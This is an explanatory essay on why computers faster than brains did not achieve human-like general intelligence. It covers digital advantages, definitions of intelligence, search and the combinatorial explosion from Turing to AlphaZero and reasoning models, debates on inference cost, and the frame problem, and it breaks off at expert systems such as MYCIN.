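# Why machines faster than brains have not matched human general intelligence

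## What machines do better than brains, and what general intelligence means

General intelligence is the ability to reach goals and learn new skills across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. It is easy to overlook because most adults have so much of it. One person can learn to drive, cook in a strange kitchen, follow an argument about rent and pick up a new card game in an evening. Electronic computers have outdone people at arithmetic since the 1940s, and their parts switch millions of times faster than nerve cells, yet for about seventy years no program could handle nearly as wide a range of tasks as a person. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), psychology and neuroscience have explained the shortfall in several ways, not all of them compatible.

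In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), the cognitive scientists McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton asked, "What makes people smarter than machines? They certainly are not quicker or more precise." They wrote that people were far better at picking out objects in a natural scene, understanding language, making plans that suit the circumstances, and improving at all of these with practice. The usual explanation at the time was that nobody had yet written the right software. They thought this was partly right, but their own answer was that the brain's basic design suits tasks in which many vague pieces of information affect the outcome at once. McClelland describes reaching from his keyboard for a small knob next to a coffee mug. The mug, the terminal, the starting position of his hand and the joints of his arm all constrained the movement, and he found himself grasping the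 knob with his hand upside down. A machine that processes such constraints one at a time takes longer with each one added, whereas people tend to get faster when they have more information.

### Ten digital advantages

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a fuller list of machines' advantages over brains in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), with five entries for hardware and five for software. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, reproduces the list on its page *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

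The first advantage of machines is speed. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a 2 GHz microprocessor completes two billion cycles, ten million times as many. Bostrom infers that anything a brain does in under a second can take no more than about a hundred sequential steps, so the brain must do much of its work in parallel. Nerve fibres also carry signals at only 120 metres per second or less, while optical links between processors carry them at the speed of light, 300 million metres per second. Signal speed limits how large a system can be. If any two parts must be able to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds, a brain can fill at most about 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic system could be as big as a dwarf planet.

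Computers can also have more parts. A human brain has somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, and the skull and the body's energy supply limit how many it can have, while a computer can fill a warehouse. Bostrom puts human working memory at four or five chunks (a chunk is one familiar item, such as a word or a known date). He warns against comparing that figure directly with a computer's working memory, but expects machines to hold more in working memory at once. For long-term memory, he cites an estimate of about a billion bits, roughly a hundredth of what a cheap smartphone held at the time. His last hardware entry covers several advantages: transistors are more reliable than neurons, they do not tire after a few hours or decay after some decades, and engineers can attach millions of extra sensors. Despite these advantages, Bostrom thought in 2014 that the brain's total computing power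 still compared well with that of computers.

The list also includes advantages of software. Programmers can change a program and observe the results, which surgeons cannot do with a brain (editability). They can make as many exact copies as the hardware allows (duplicability). Copies that share a goal need not disagree about it (goal coordination). They can also exchange what they have learned as files, so a billion copies could update every hour with whatever any of them had learned in the previous hour (memory sharing). Bostrom notes that memory sharing requires both minds to store their knowledge in the same format.

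His tenth entry is new modules. A module is a part of a system that does one kind of job and exchanges only limited information with the rest. Seeing a room full of furniture feels easier than solving a page of geometry problems, even though working out a three-dimensional scene from two flat patterns of light takes an enormous amount of computation. Bostrom argues that this is because people are born with neural machinery for vision but must work through geometry problems with slow, general-purpose thought. He suggests that an artificial mind could have similar machinery for engineering, programming or business strategy, and would then find these as easy as people find seeing.

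Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) covered much of the same material two years before Bostrom's book, and compared copying a digital mind with raising a child. A child takes nine months to gestate and two or three decades to become productive, and raising one in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years. A copy of a digital mind needs only access to the hardware that runs it. On cooperation, Sotala starts from the economist Mancur Olson's finding that large groups of self-interested people struggle to get even things they all want, because each member gains by leaving the work to others. Identical copies without self-interest would not have this problem. A commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies questions whether it is that simple, since some self-interest may turn out to be useful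 to any very capable machine.

Sotala also includes human handicaps, which Bostrom's ten entries leave out. People asked how much a company will grow in five years tend to answer an easier question, how fast it has grown so far, without noticing the switch. They may also hold beliefs because the beliefs are socially useful, such as overrating their own chances to win allies. A digital mind might be able to remove these habits, or might never have them.

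### What the advantages depend on

Every entry on these lists compares a mind running on chips with a mind running on neurons, so the lists assume that the machine mind already exists. Speed, copying and storage increase what an algorithm (the step-by-step method a program follows) already does, but they don't supply the algorithm. The IEET commentary mentions the same condition in passing: speed favours machines *if* they can acquire the competencies that general intelligence requires.

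McClelland (2009), in *Is a Machine Realization of Truly Human-Like Intelligence Achievable?*, returned to the 1986 question. Desktop computers were by then several million times faster than the IBM 704 of 1954, with about 100,000 times its memory and a thousandth of its price. He thought more computing power might help but would not be enough alone. His example was a story about bridge whose source he could no longer trace. An expert, Dave, is about to play the last deal of the evening, and his contract looks easy. Another expert, Al, has seen all four hands and stays to watch. Dave reasons that Al would have lost interest if the deal were as simple as it seemed, so he looks for anything that could go wrong, finds one remote possibility, guards against it and wins.

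McClelland had a bridge program at home that played fairly well. If it ran a million times faster, it could examine many more lines of play before each card, and its bridge might improve. But Al's presence would still not affect its play, or that of a million copies, because the program had no way to detect who was in the room or relate that fact to the cards.

The value of raw speed is limited even for a task that the program can do. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula from 1967 for the gain from using many processors at once. If a fraction f of a job can run in parallel and there are n processors, then

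speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

If 90 per cent of a job can be split among processors working in parallel, a million processors finish it just under ten times faster than one, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. The extra processors can still be useful for handling a larger version of the problem in the same time. Better algorithms have sometimes mattered more than better hardware. Sotala reports that one standard production-planning problem became about 43 million times faster to solve between 1988 and 2003, with hardware accounting for a factor of roughly 1,000 and algorithms for roughly 43,000.

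Where a method exists that would succeed given enough time, extra speed lets a machine do things that a slower one in practice cannot, as happened with chess. Sotala also describes a possible "hardware overhang", in which hardware improves faster than software, so that the first program with general intelligence has far more computing power available than it needs. In that case, the gap between people and machines could stay wide for decades and then close quickly.

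Sotala concludes that nearly all of the software advantages require minds that are easy to understand and modify. Improving a digital mind may be straightforward if a compact theory explains intelligence, as relativity explains gravity. But if intelligence is more like a collection of separate tricks, improvement could be slow and hard even for a mind that can read its own code.

### Neural networks in brief

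Most of the later systems in this history are neural networks, which descend from the kind of model that McClelland and his co-authors promoted in 1986. A neural network is a program built from many simple units joined by connections. Each connection multiplies the signal passing through it by a number called its weight. Each unit adds up the signals it receives and sends out a signal of its own.

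The weights usually start out random. To adjust them, the training program feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the desired one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. No programmer writes the rules. In the draft textbook chapter *Parallel Distributed Processing*, Gureckis contrasts networks, whose knowledge is in the connection weights, with programs that manipulate explicit symbols by explicit rules.

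A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a long word such as "unforgettable" may take several. Its context window is the text it can take into account at one time. Anything outside the window can affect the answer only if it influenced the model's weights during training, and the weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

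Some of Bostrom's entries apply to such systems almost literally. The weights are a file, and copying it copies everything the network learned in training. Editability is harder to achieve because, as Sotala had in mind, it is difficult to know which of the billions of numbers to change, even though changing any one of them is trivial. Training also weakens the point about speed and algorithms, because it uses computation to find the program as well as to run it. The later dispute about scale is about how far that can go. In the abstract of ISI's *Are People Still Smarter than Machines?*, a talk given about a third of a century after the 1986 chapter, McClelland credited neural networks with dominance over people at chess and Go and with breakthroughs in vision and language, but he still thought they had not captured everything that people can do.

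### Two definitions of general intelligence

Judgements like McClelland's depend on what counts as intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two theorists of machine learning, collected some seventy definitions and boiled them down to one idea: an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different kinds of environment. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, then turned the idea into a formula:

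Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The agent π is any rule that picks the next action from the history so far. An environment μ is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward, such as a game, a puzzle or a maze. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. E contains every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. Υ(π), the weighted total of V across all the environments in E, is the agent's universal intelligence.

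The remaining term, 2^(−K(μ)), gives simpler environments more weight. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 20-bit description has about a thousandth the weight of one with a 10-bit description. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

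Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does very badly on this measure because it collects a high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. They rank it below a trivial learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after each observation and repeats the best one 90% of the time.

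No program can compute K exactly, so the formula cannot serve directly as a test, although *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) gives a way to estimate the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter also concede that much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses, and that a person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

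François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that performance is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can produce skill by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited practice. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, non-champion players had found strategies that beat it reliably. Skill at chess is good evidence of general intelligence in a person, who must have learned the game with abilities that are useful for other things too, but in a machine it may be evidence only of the programmers' intelligence.

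Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how much new skill a system gets out of what it started with and what it has experienced. For each task, the score is roughly

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that neither the starting system nor the best solution to the practice examples contains. The score is an average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much people value each one. Chollet thinks a universal scale makes no sense because human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024),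 a commentary written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it.

Deep Blue scores low under both definitions, but they give different results for a giant look-up table, an impossibly large list of stored answers covering every situation in a great many environments. The philosopher Ned Block had raised this case against tests of outward behaviour. Legg and Hutter accepted that if the table performs well across a wide range of environments, its score is high, however absurd its inner workings. Suppose the table collects all the available reward in every environment, 1.0, while a quick learner that starts with little knowledge makes some early mistakes and collects 0.7. The table then scores higher on Legg and Hutter's formula, whatever the weights. Chollet's score reverses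 the order if we use the following invented values for a typical task. The table has priors of 0.98, no experience and a generalization difficulty of 0.02, so it scores 1.0 × 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.02. The learner has priors of 0.2, experience of 0.3 and a generalization difficulty of 0.5, so it scores 0.7 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 0.7.

Neither definition counts speed itself, so a program that runs ten million times faster than another but gives the same answers after the same practice gets the same score. In Legg and Hutter's scheme, the agent and the environment take turns, and the length of a turn doesn't matter. They say that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Chollet mentions efficiency in computation, time and energy as possible additions but leaves them out of his main measure.

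People now dispute whether machines still lack general intelligence, after claims in 2026 that some have reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning general intelligence at about the human level. The answer depends partly on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems easily meet them, and that Chollet's definition may be so narrow that it tests only aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

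## Faster search and the combinatorial explosion, from 1950

Computers were faster than brains before anyone seriously tried to make them think. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, estimated that the parts of the machines then in use worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He called this a "margin of safety" to cover losses of speed, and thought computers probably did not need to be any faster. His test of success was a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that within about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

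Turing thought the problem was "mainly one of programming". He estimated that playing the imitation game well would take perhaps a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace might finish in fifty years if none of their work had to be discarded. Hoping for a quicker way, he suggested programming the mind of a child and then educating it. He also noticed a difficulty that would occupy the field for decades. At each stage of a logical argument, the rules permit a great many valid next steps, and a brilliant reasoner differs from a "footling" one in choosing well among them.

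### Programs that search

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw worked directly on the problem of choice. According to Laird and Rosenbloom's *The Research of Allen Newell* (1992), Newell had as a student taken every course taught by the mathematician George Pólya. Pólya taught problem solving by heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but aren't guaranteed to. Their Logic Theorist (1956), a program that used such rules to look for proofs in formal logic, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. The alternative, which Newell, Simon and Shaw nicknamed the British Museum algorithm, was to generate every possible proof in order of length until the right one turned up.

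Their next program, the General Problem Solver, kept its problem-solving method separate from the facts of each problem. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference, and looked for an action that would reduce it. If the goal is to get a child to school, the difference is distance, which driving reduces. If the car won't start, getting a working battery becomes the new goal.

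On 14 November 1957 Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years: a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem, a computer would compose music that critics found valuable, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the speech. A passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) contains a broader prediction, that in a "visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems people had applied their minds to.

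### What speed buys

A chess program of this kind looks ahead by listing its available moves, the opponent's replies to each, and its own answers to those replies, then scoring the positions at the end. These moves form a search tree that branches at every turn, and the rapid growth in the number of branches is called the combinatorial explosion. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking two turns ahead (one by each player) means examining 35 × 35 = 1,225 positions. Looking four turns ahead means examining 1.5 million, and six turns 1.8 billion. A whole game of 80 turns has around 10^123 possible courses, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

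With b choices per turn, searching to a depth of d turns means examining about b^d positions. A machine that can examine N positions in the time allowed therefore reaches a depth of ln(N)/ln(b). A machine s times faster examines sN positions, which takes it deeper by

extra depth = ln(s) / ln(b).

For s = 1,000 and b = 35, the extra depth is 6.91/3.56, or about 1.9 turns, however deep the slower machine could already search.

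A program can search faster by skipping branches that cannot matter. Suppose it has worked out that move A leads at worst to an even position. It turns to move B and finds a reply that lets the opponent capture the program's queen. It can drop B without examining the other 34 replies, since B is already worse than A. This method, alpha-beta pruning, never changes the final choice of move. If the program examines the best moves first every time, it has to examine only about the square root of the full number of positions, as though each turn offered 5.9 choices instead of 35. Real programs don't always examine the best moves first, so they examine somewhat more positions than this.

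The table shows how many more turns ahead a machine can search if it is a thousand times faster, which was Turing's margin, or ten million times faster, which was Bostrom's ratio of microprocessor speed to neuron speed.

| Game | 1,000 times faster | 10 million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Go (b = 250) | 1.25 | 2.9 |
| Chess (b = 35) | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Chess with ideal alpha-beta pruning (b ≈ 5.9) | 3.9 | 9.1 |

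A Go program that used Turing's whole margin of safety for blind search could therefore look little more than one turn further ahead. But people face the same tree with far slower parts, so the explosion alone can't explain why they did better. A good player looks at very few moves, mostly the right ones. If search was the obstacle, machines should catch up wherever somebody found a quick way to tell good branches from bad, or wherever hardware became fast enough to do without one.

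### The Lighthill report

By the early 1970s, the ten years had passed without Simon's chess champion appearing. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, whether AI deserved its funding. His survey opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which also contains replies from researchers. Lighthill found widespread disappointment and singled out one general cause, a failure to recognise what the combinatorial explosion implied. He wrote that in automatic theorem proving, the explosion rapidly cancelled out any advantage from more powerful computers. Speech recognition that learned from many speakers seemed feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits.

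He accepted that some programs worked. DENDRAL, for example, inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. But it worked because chemists had put a great deal of detailed chemical knowledge into it, and he thought every success relied on people supplying specialist knowledge in this way. He said general problem-solving programs had always disappointed on real problems. The best chess programs played like experienced amateurs at an English county club, and even that depended on a scoring formula written by people. In his view, people supplied the intelligence and the machine contributed "its speed, reliability and biddability".

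The strongest counter-example was Terry Winograd's 1971 program, which held a typed conversation in ordinary English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill admired it but pointed out that a large computer could barely sustain a slow conversation about a few blocks. He argued that the combinatorial explosion would make it extremely hard to extend the program to a much wider subject, and concluded that a general-purpose program was "as remote as ever". A wider subject would also have worsened the frame problem, which is the difficulty of working out which facts an action leaves unchanged.

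Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist, replied in the same volume that Lighthill had misdescribed the work he condemned. Lighthill treated that work as a bridge between automation and the study of the brain, with little purpose of its own, while Sutherland considered it basic research into the mechanisms that can produce intelligent behaviour. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, noted in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and listed many authors but no specific papers. Lighthill's view nevertheless prevailed where funding was concerned. British academics and their main funding body lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, until a government programme revived the work after 1982.

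Lighthill's arithmetic was correct, and so was his forecast that no highly general system would appear in the twentieth century. He was less reliable about particular tasks, and thought machine reading of handwriting was "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read cheques. He also assumed that people had to supply the knowledge about which branches to follow. He noted that nobody at the time considered learning programs applicable to chess, but he gave no reason why that should remain so.

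### Deep Blue

Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½, about thirty years later than Simon had predicted and by a method he had not favoured. The biographical page *Herbert A. Simon* explains that his own chess programs imitated the highly selective search of human players rather than relying on massive computing power to make up for missing chess knowledge. Deep Blue had 480 chips built solely for chess and examined up to 200 million positions a second.

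At that rate, the machine could search about 36 billion positions in the three minutes or so that tournament rules allow for a move. By the formula above, it would search just under 7 turns ahead without pruning and nearly 14 with ideal pruning. Deep Blue searched about 12 turns ahead, and much further along lines of checks and captures. IBM estimated that Kasparov considered about three positions a second. Deep Blue won by only one point, although its speed would have let it search at least five turns further than Kasparov, and perhaps ten, if he had been searching the same tree in the same way.

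The skill did not transfer because so much of it was specific to chess. The chips generated only chess moves. The scoring formula had about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king or a rook on an open file, and engineers had adjusted their weights with the help of grandmasters. None of these features applies to other games or to tasks such as cooking. The general technique of tree search with pruning, which programmers had used since the 1950s, did carry over, but it contained no knowledge of any particular subject, so programmers had to write a new scoring formula for each one.

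Nobody managed to write a formula that could judge Go positions well. Strong players judge a position by its overall shape and find it very hard to put their reasons into numbers. With 250 choices a turn, programs could not search far enough ahead to make up for the lack of that judgment. In 1997, the year Deep Blue won at chess, Go programs still lost to strong amateurs who gave them large head starts. Faster hardware alone did not close that gap over the following decade.

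### AlphaZero

AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, used neural networks to beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It had learned partly from records of human games. AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, started with only the rules and learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself.

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and produces a probability for each legal move, higher for more promising moves, and an estimate of who will win. The search then makes many trips down the tree of possible moves. On each trip it favours moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well on earlier trips, with a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, it runs the network there and uses the estimate to update the value of each move that led to it. After several hundred trips, the program plays the move it has tried most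 often.

Training uses the search to improve the network. After each game of self-play, the training program adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities move closer to the choices the search made, and its estimates move closer to the game's result. The next search begins with better suggestions, so its choices become better training material. For chess, DeepMind ran this loop for nine hours and 44 million games on thousands of specialised processors.

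In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional chess programs, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. The formula helps to explain how AlphaZero could win while examining a thousandth as many positions, because lowering b increases search depth far more than raising speed does. If, for illustration, the network narrowed 35 legal moves to three worth considering, the 3.6 million positions AlphaZero examines in a minute would take it nearly 14 turns deep, compared with about 4 if it considered all 35.

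The comparison somewhat overstates AlphaZero's efficiency. Running a large neural network on one position takes much more arithmetic than Stockfish's scoring formula did, and the count of positions excludes training, which in effect did much of the search in advance. Even so, the result contradicted the assumption behind Lighthill's pessimism, because no person had told the program which moves deserved attention. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton used this history as part of his case for general methods that exploit computation.

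The same learning procedure worked for all three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and the chess network was useless at Go. The procedure also depended on two things that games have and most situations in life lack: exact rules, which let the program simulate the consequences of any move, and a definite result at the end.

### Reasoning models

Language models brought search to a much wider range of problems. A model chooses each token from about 100,000, so there are about 10^50 possible ten-token passages. Making the machine a thousand times faster would extend a blind search by only about 0.6 of a token. But a trained model gives almost all of those passages a negligible probability, much as AlphaZero's network does with most legal moves. It can therefore produce sensible text without search, and until 2024 most models did so.

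A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This helps because a model performs a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. If it has to answer 47 × 86 immediately, it must do the whole calculation within that fixed amount. If it first writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, both results are in its context window, and only an easy addition remains. A longer chain also lets the model try an approach, detect that it fails and go back. The computation a trained model does in this way while working on a problem is called inference-time compute.

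OpenAI released o1, its first model of this type, in September 2024. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the choices that led to correct answers more likely.

Repeated sampling is another way to spend inference-time compute. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

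1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a hard problem 2 per cent of the time has an 18 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts and an 87 per cent chance in a hundred. Another hundred attempts raise that only to 98 per cent.

These successes are useful only if someone can recognise them. A programmer can run tests on a hundred candidate programs and keep one that passes, and a proof checker can do the same for formal proofs. Without such a check, the usual substitute is to take the most common answer. This works if the model's errors are scattered. But if it gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to be chosen. For a business plan or a diagnosis, telling which of a hundred attempts is good may be nearly as hard as producing a good one.

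### The price of longer reasoning

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an essay of October 2025, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord compared how much OpenAI's reasoning models gained from more RL training and from reasoning for longer. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, 100 times more inference-time compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent. The scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale. If one unit of compute gives 20 per cent, ten units give about 50 and a hundred give 80, so the second 30 points take ten times as much extra compute as the first. Ord found a similar slope for several other combinations of model and test, though some levelled off sooner.

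RL training improved the scores only half as steeply. A hundredfold increase in RL training raised the AIME score from about 33 to 66 per cent, so raising it from 20 to 80 would take a 10,000-fold increase. Training curves for o1's successor, o3, were roughly similar. In an earlier analysis, Ord (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on three tests and attributed 82, 63 and 92 per cent of the improvement to longer reasoning, which RL had made possible, and the rest to RL training directly.

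Ord was pessimistic about cost. Reinforcement learning (RL) had been cheap because it initially cost about 1 per cent as much as a model's main training on text. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total training bill by 5.5. Longer reasoning then becomes the main way to turn more computation into better results, and a company must pay for it every time somebody uses the model. Ord also argued that longer reasoning gives a model more time without making it more intelligent.

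*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, disputed both the size of the burden and how long it would last. Epoch AI agreed that more inference often improves performance more than extra RL does, but estimated that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost after allowing for its higher price per token. At the fastest estimated rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

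Epoch AI also doubted the figure of 10,000. Ord relied mainly on a chart with few points, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from its horizontal axis. A better RL method can also more than double the slope.

The two sides were partly measuring different things, since Ord was describing the newest abilities when they first appear and Epoch AI was tracking the price of abilities that already exist. Both could be right, in which case the hardest tasks machines can do will always be expensive at first but cheap a year later. The evidence for falling costs also has limits. A threefold drop in eight months is about fivefold in a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, and Epoch AI conceded that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. However, such imitation weakens Ord's distinction between time and intelligence, because a smaller model can learn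 from a large model's long reasoning and then do the same work with less search, as happened inside AlphaZero.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputed Ord's related claim that the hourly cost of the most capable systems is rising exponentially. It found that time horizons (the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes at a given success rate) still doubled about every three months when it capped spending on each task at 1/32 of what a person would cost. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that longer tasks naturally take more computation. If a model costs $5 to run on a job that costs $100 in human wages, and $50 on one that costs $1,000, its cost rises tenfold but stays the same relative to a person's. On that evidence, recent models have not gained their longer horizons simply by spending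 more for each hour of human work.

Very long chains of thought may also run into the limits of the context window. Ord notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, can take in a million tokens and must summarize its earlier reasoning beyond that length. He guesses that returns fall off at that point, but the usual measurements stop before it. He is more definite that the skills that benefit from RL training, and to a lesser degree from longer reasoning, are those whose results a program can verify and which companies care enough about to train. Benchmarks consist largely of such tasks, so in his view rising scores have become a poorer guide to how well models do everything else.

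## Separate modules and the problem of combining them, from 1969

Search works once somebody has stated the problem. A chess program, for example, never has to determine whether the weather is relevant. By the end of the 1960s, researchers had programs that each did one job of this kind. An obvious way to widen a machine's abilities was to build many of these programs and connect them. But an everyday problem may depend on a fact held in any of them, and nobody knows in advance which one.

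### What modules gain and lose

Engineers like modules because they can build, test and replace each part alone. Suppose a machine has ten parts, each of which can be in ten states. If the parts don't affect each other, an engineer can test them one at a time and check only 100 cases, but if every part can affect every other, there are ten billion combinations. Separate teams can also work on separate modules, and a team can replace its module with a better one as long as the new one takes in and sends out the same kinds of information.

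The drawback is that each module has access to little of the information in the others. Take a telephone service in which one module turns the caller's speech into text and another composes the reply. A caller who has been talking about a birthday cake asks for "four candles", and the first module transcribes it as "fork handles". The earlier conversation would have resolved the ambiguity, but only the second module has access to it. The second module receives only words, so it can't detect that a caller is crying. An engineer could add channels for the topic and tone of voice, but somebody has to think of each channel beforehand, and each one makes the modules harder to test separately. Integration means using information from any part of a system on the problem at hand, and people seem to manage it without anyone having planned the channels.

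### The frame problem

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty they had met in using formal logic to work out what would be true after a series of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with a red object in a house and two rules. The first rule is that painting an object gives it the new colour, and the second is that moving an object puts it in the new place. Somebody paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. The object is now obviously blue and in the garden, but the two rules imply only that it is in the garden, because they do not rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

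The programmer therefore has to add statements, called frame axioms, that moving an object does not change its colour and that painting it does not change its position. McCarthy's abstract *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) uses painted blocks to show why so many are needed, since painting one block also leaves the colour and position of every other block unchanged.

A program with M actions and N facts needs up to M × N statements about which facts each action leaves unchanged. With 50 actions and 100 facts, if each action changes two facts, the program needs 100 statements about what changes and 50 × 98 = 4,900 about what does not. Adding one fact can require 50 more of these. A household robot with 1,000 actions and 100,000 facts would need nearly 100 million.

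The natural remedy is a default rule that everything stays as it was unless there is evidence to the contrary. Ordinary logic can't express this, because adding a statement never removes a conclusion that already followed from the others. A program that has concluded that a moved block is still red should withdraw the conclusion when told that the block landed in a pot of paint. Researchers developed new logics that allow such withdrawals, but these had surprising faults. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published the best-known example in 1987. In their example, somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. A program that assumes as few changes as possible finds two equally good stories. Either the man dies, which is the sensible conclusion, or the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and he survives. Each story has one change after the loading, so the program can't choose between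 them by counting changes.

Raymond Reiter's 1991 solution was to write one statement for each fact, covering every way that fact can change. For example, a block is red after an action if the action painted it red, or if it was already red and the action did not paint it another colour. The program with 100 facts then needs 100 of these statements instead of 4,900. The method requires the programmer to know everything that can change a fact, which is realistic for blocks on a table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the logical problem as "more-or-less solved".

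### The problem of relevance

Philosophers saw a harder problem behind the logical one. When a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard, the cup's location changes but the teapot's does not. If a spoon was resting in the cup, it moves too. A robot that knew as much as a person would not have time to check every stored fact each time it moved an arm. Many programs used what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, updating only the facts directly involved in the action. This is fast, but a program that does it would miss the change in the spoon's location.

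To do better, the robot would have to pick out the relevant facts, and these depend on what it is trying to do. Taking out the cup matters because the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or because part of the shelf is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that if a programmer wrote rules for recognising each context, the program would need a wider context to apply them, and a still wider one to recognise that context. Another philosopher, Jerry Fodor, compared the robot's problem to Hamlet's problem of knowing when to stop thinking.

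One reply is that people also miss things, as when they knock over cups or forget spoons, so a machine with good rules of thumb might be no worse off. Fodor answered that this leaves open the main question of how the rule of thumb finds the right place to look. Another reply is that a huge store of knowledge need not be slow to use, since web search engines can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" among billions in a fraction of a second. But in that case a person has already chosen the two words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the real mystery as how a machine would work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant.

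### MYCIN and Cyc

In practice, engineers could avoid the relevance problem by limiting each program to a narrow subject. In the 1970s and 1980s they built expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge in hand-written rules. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used about 500 rules to recommend antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. A typical rule is roughly that if the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, there is fairly strong evidence (0.7 out of 1) that they are *Bacteroides*.

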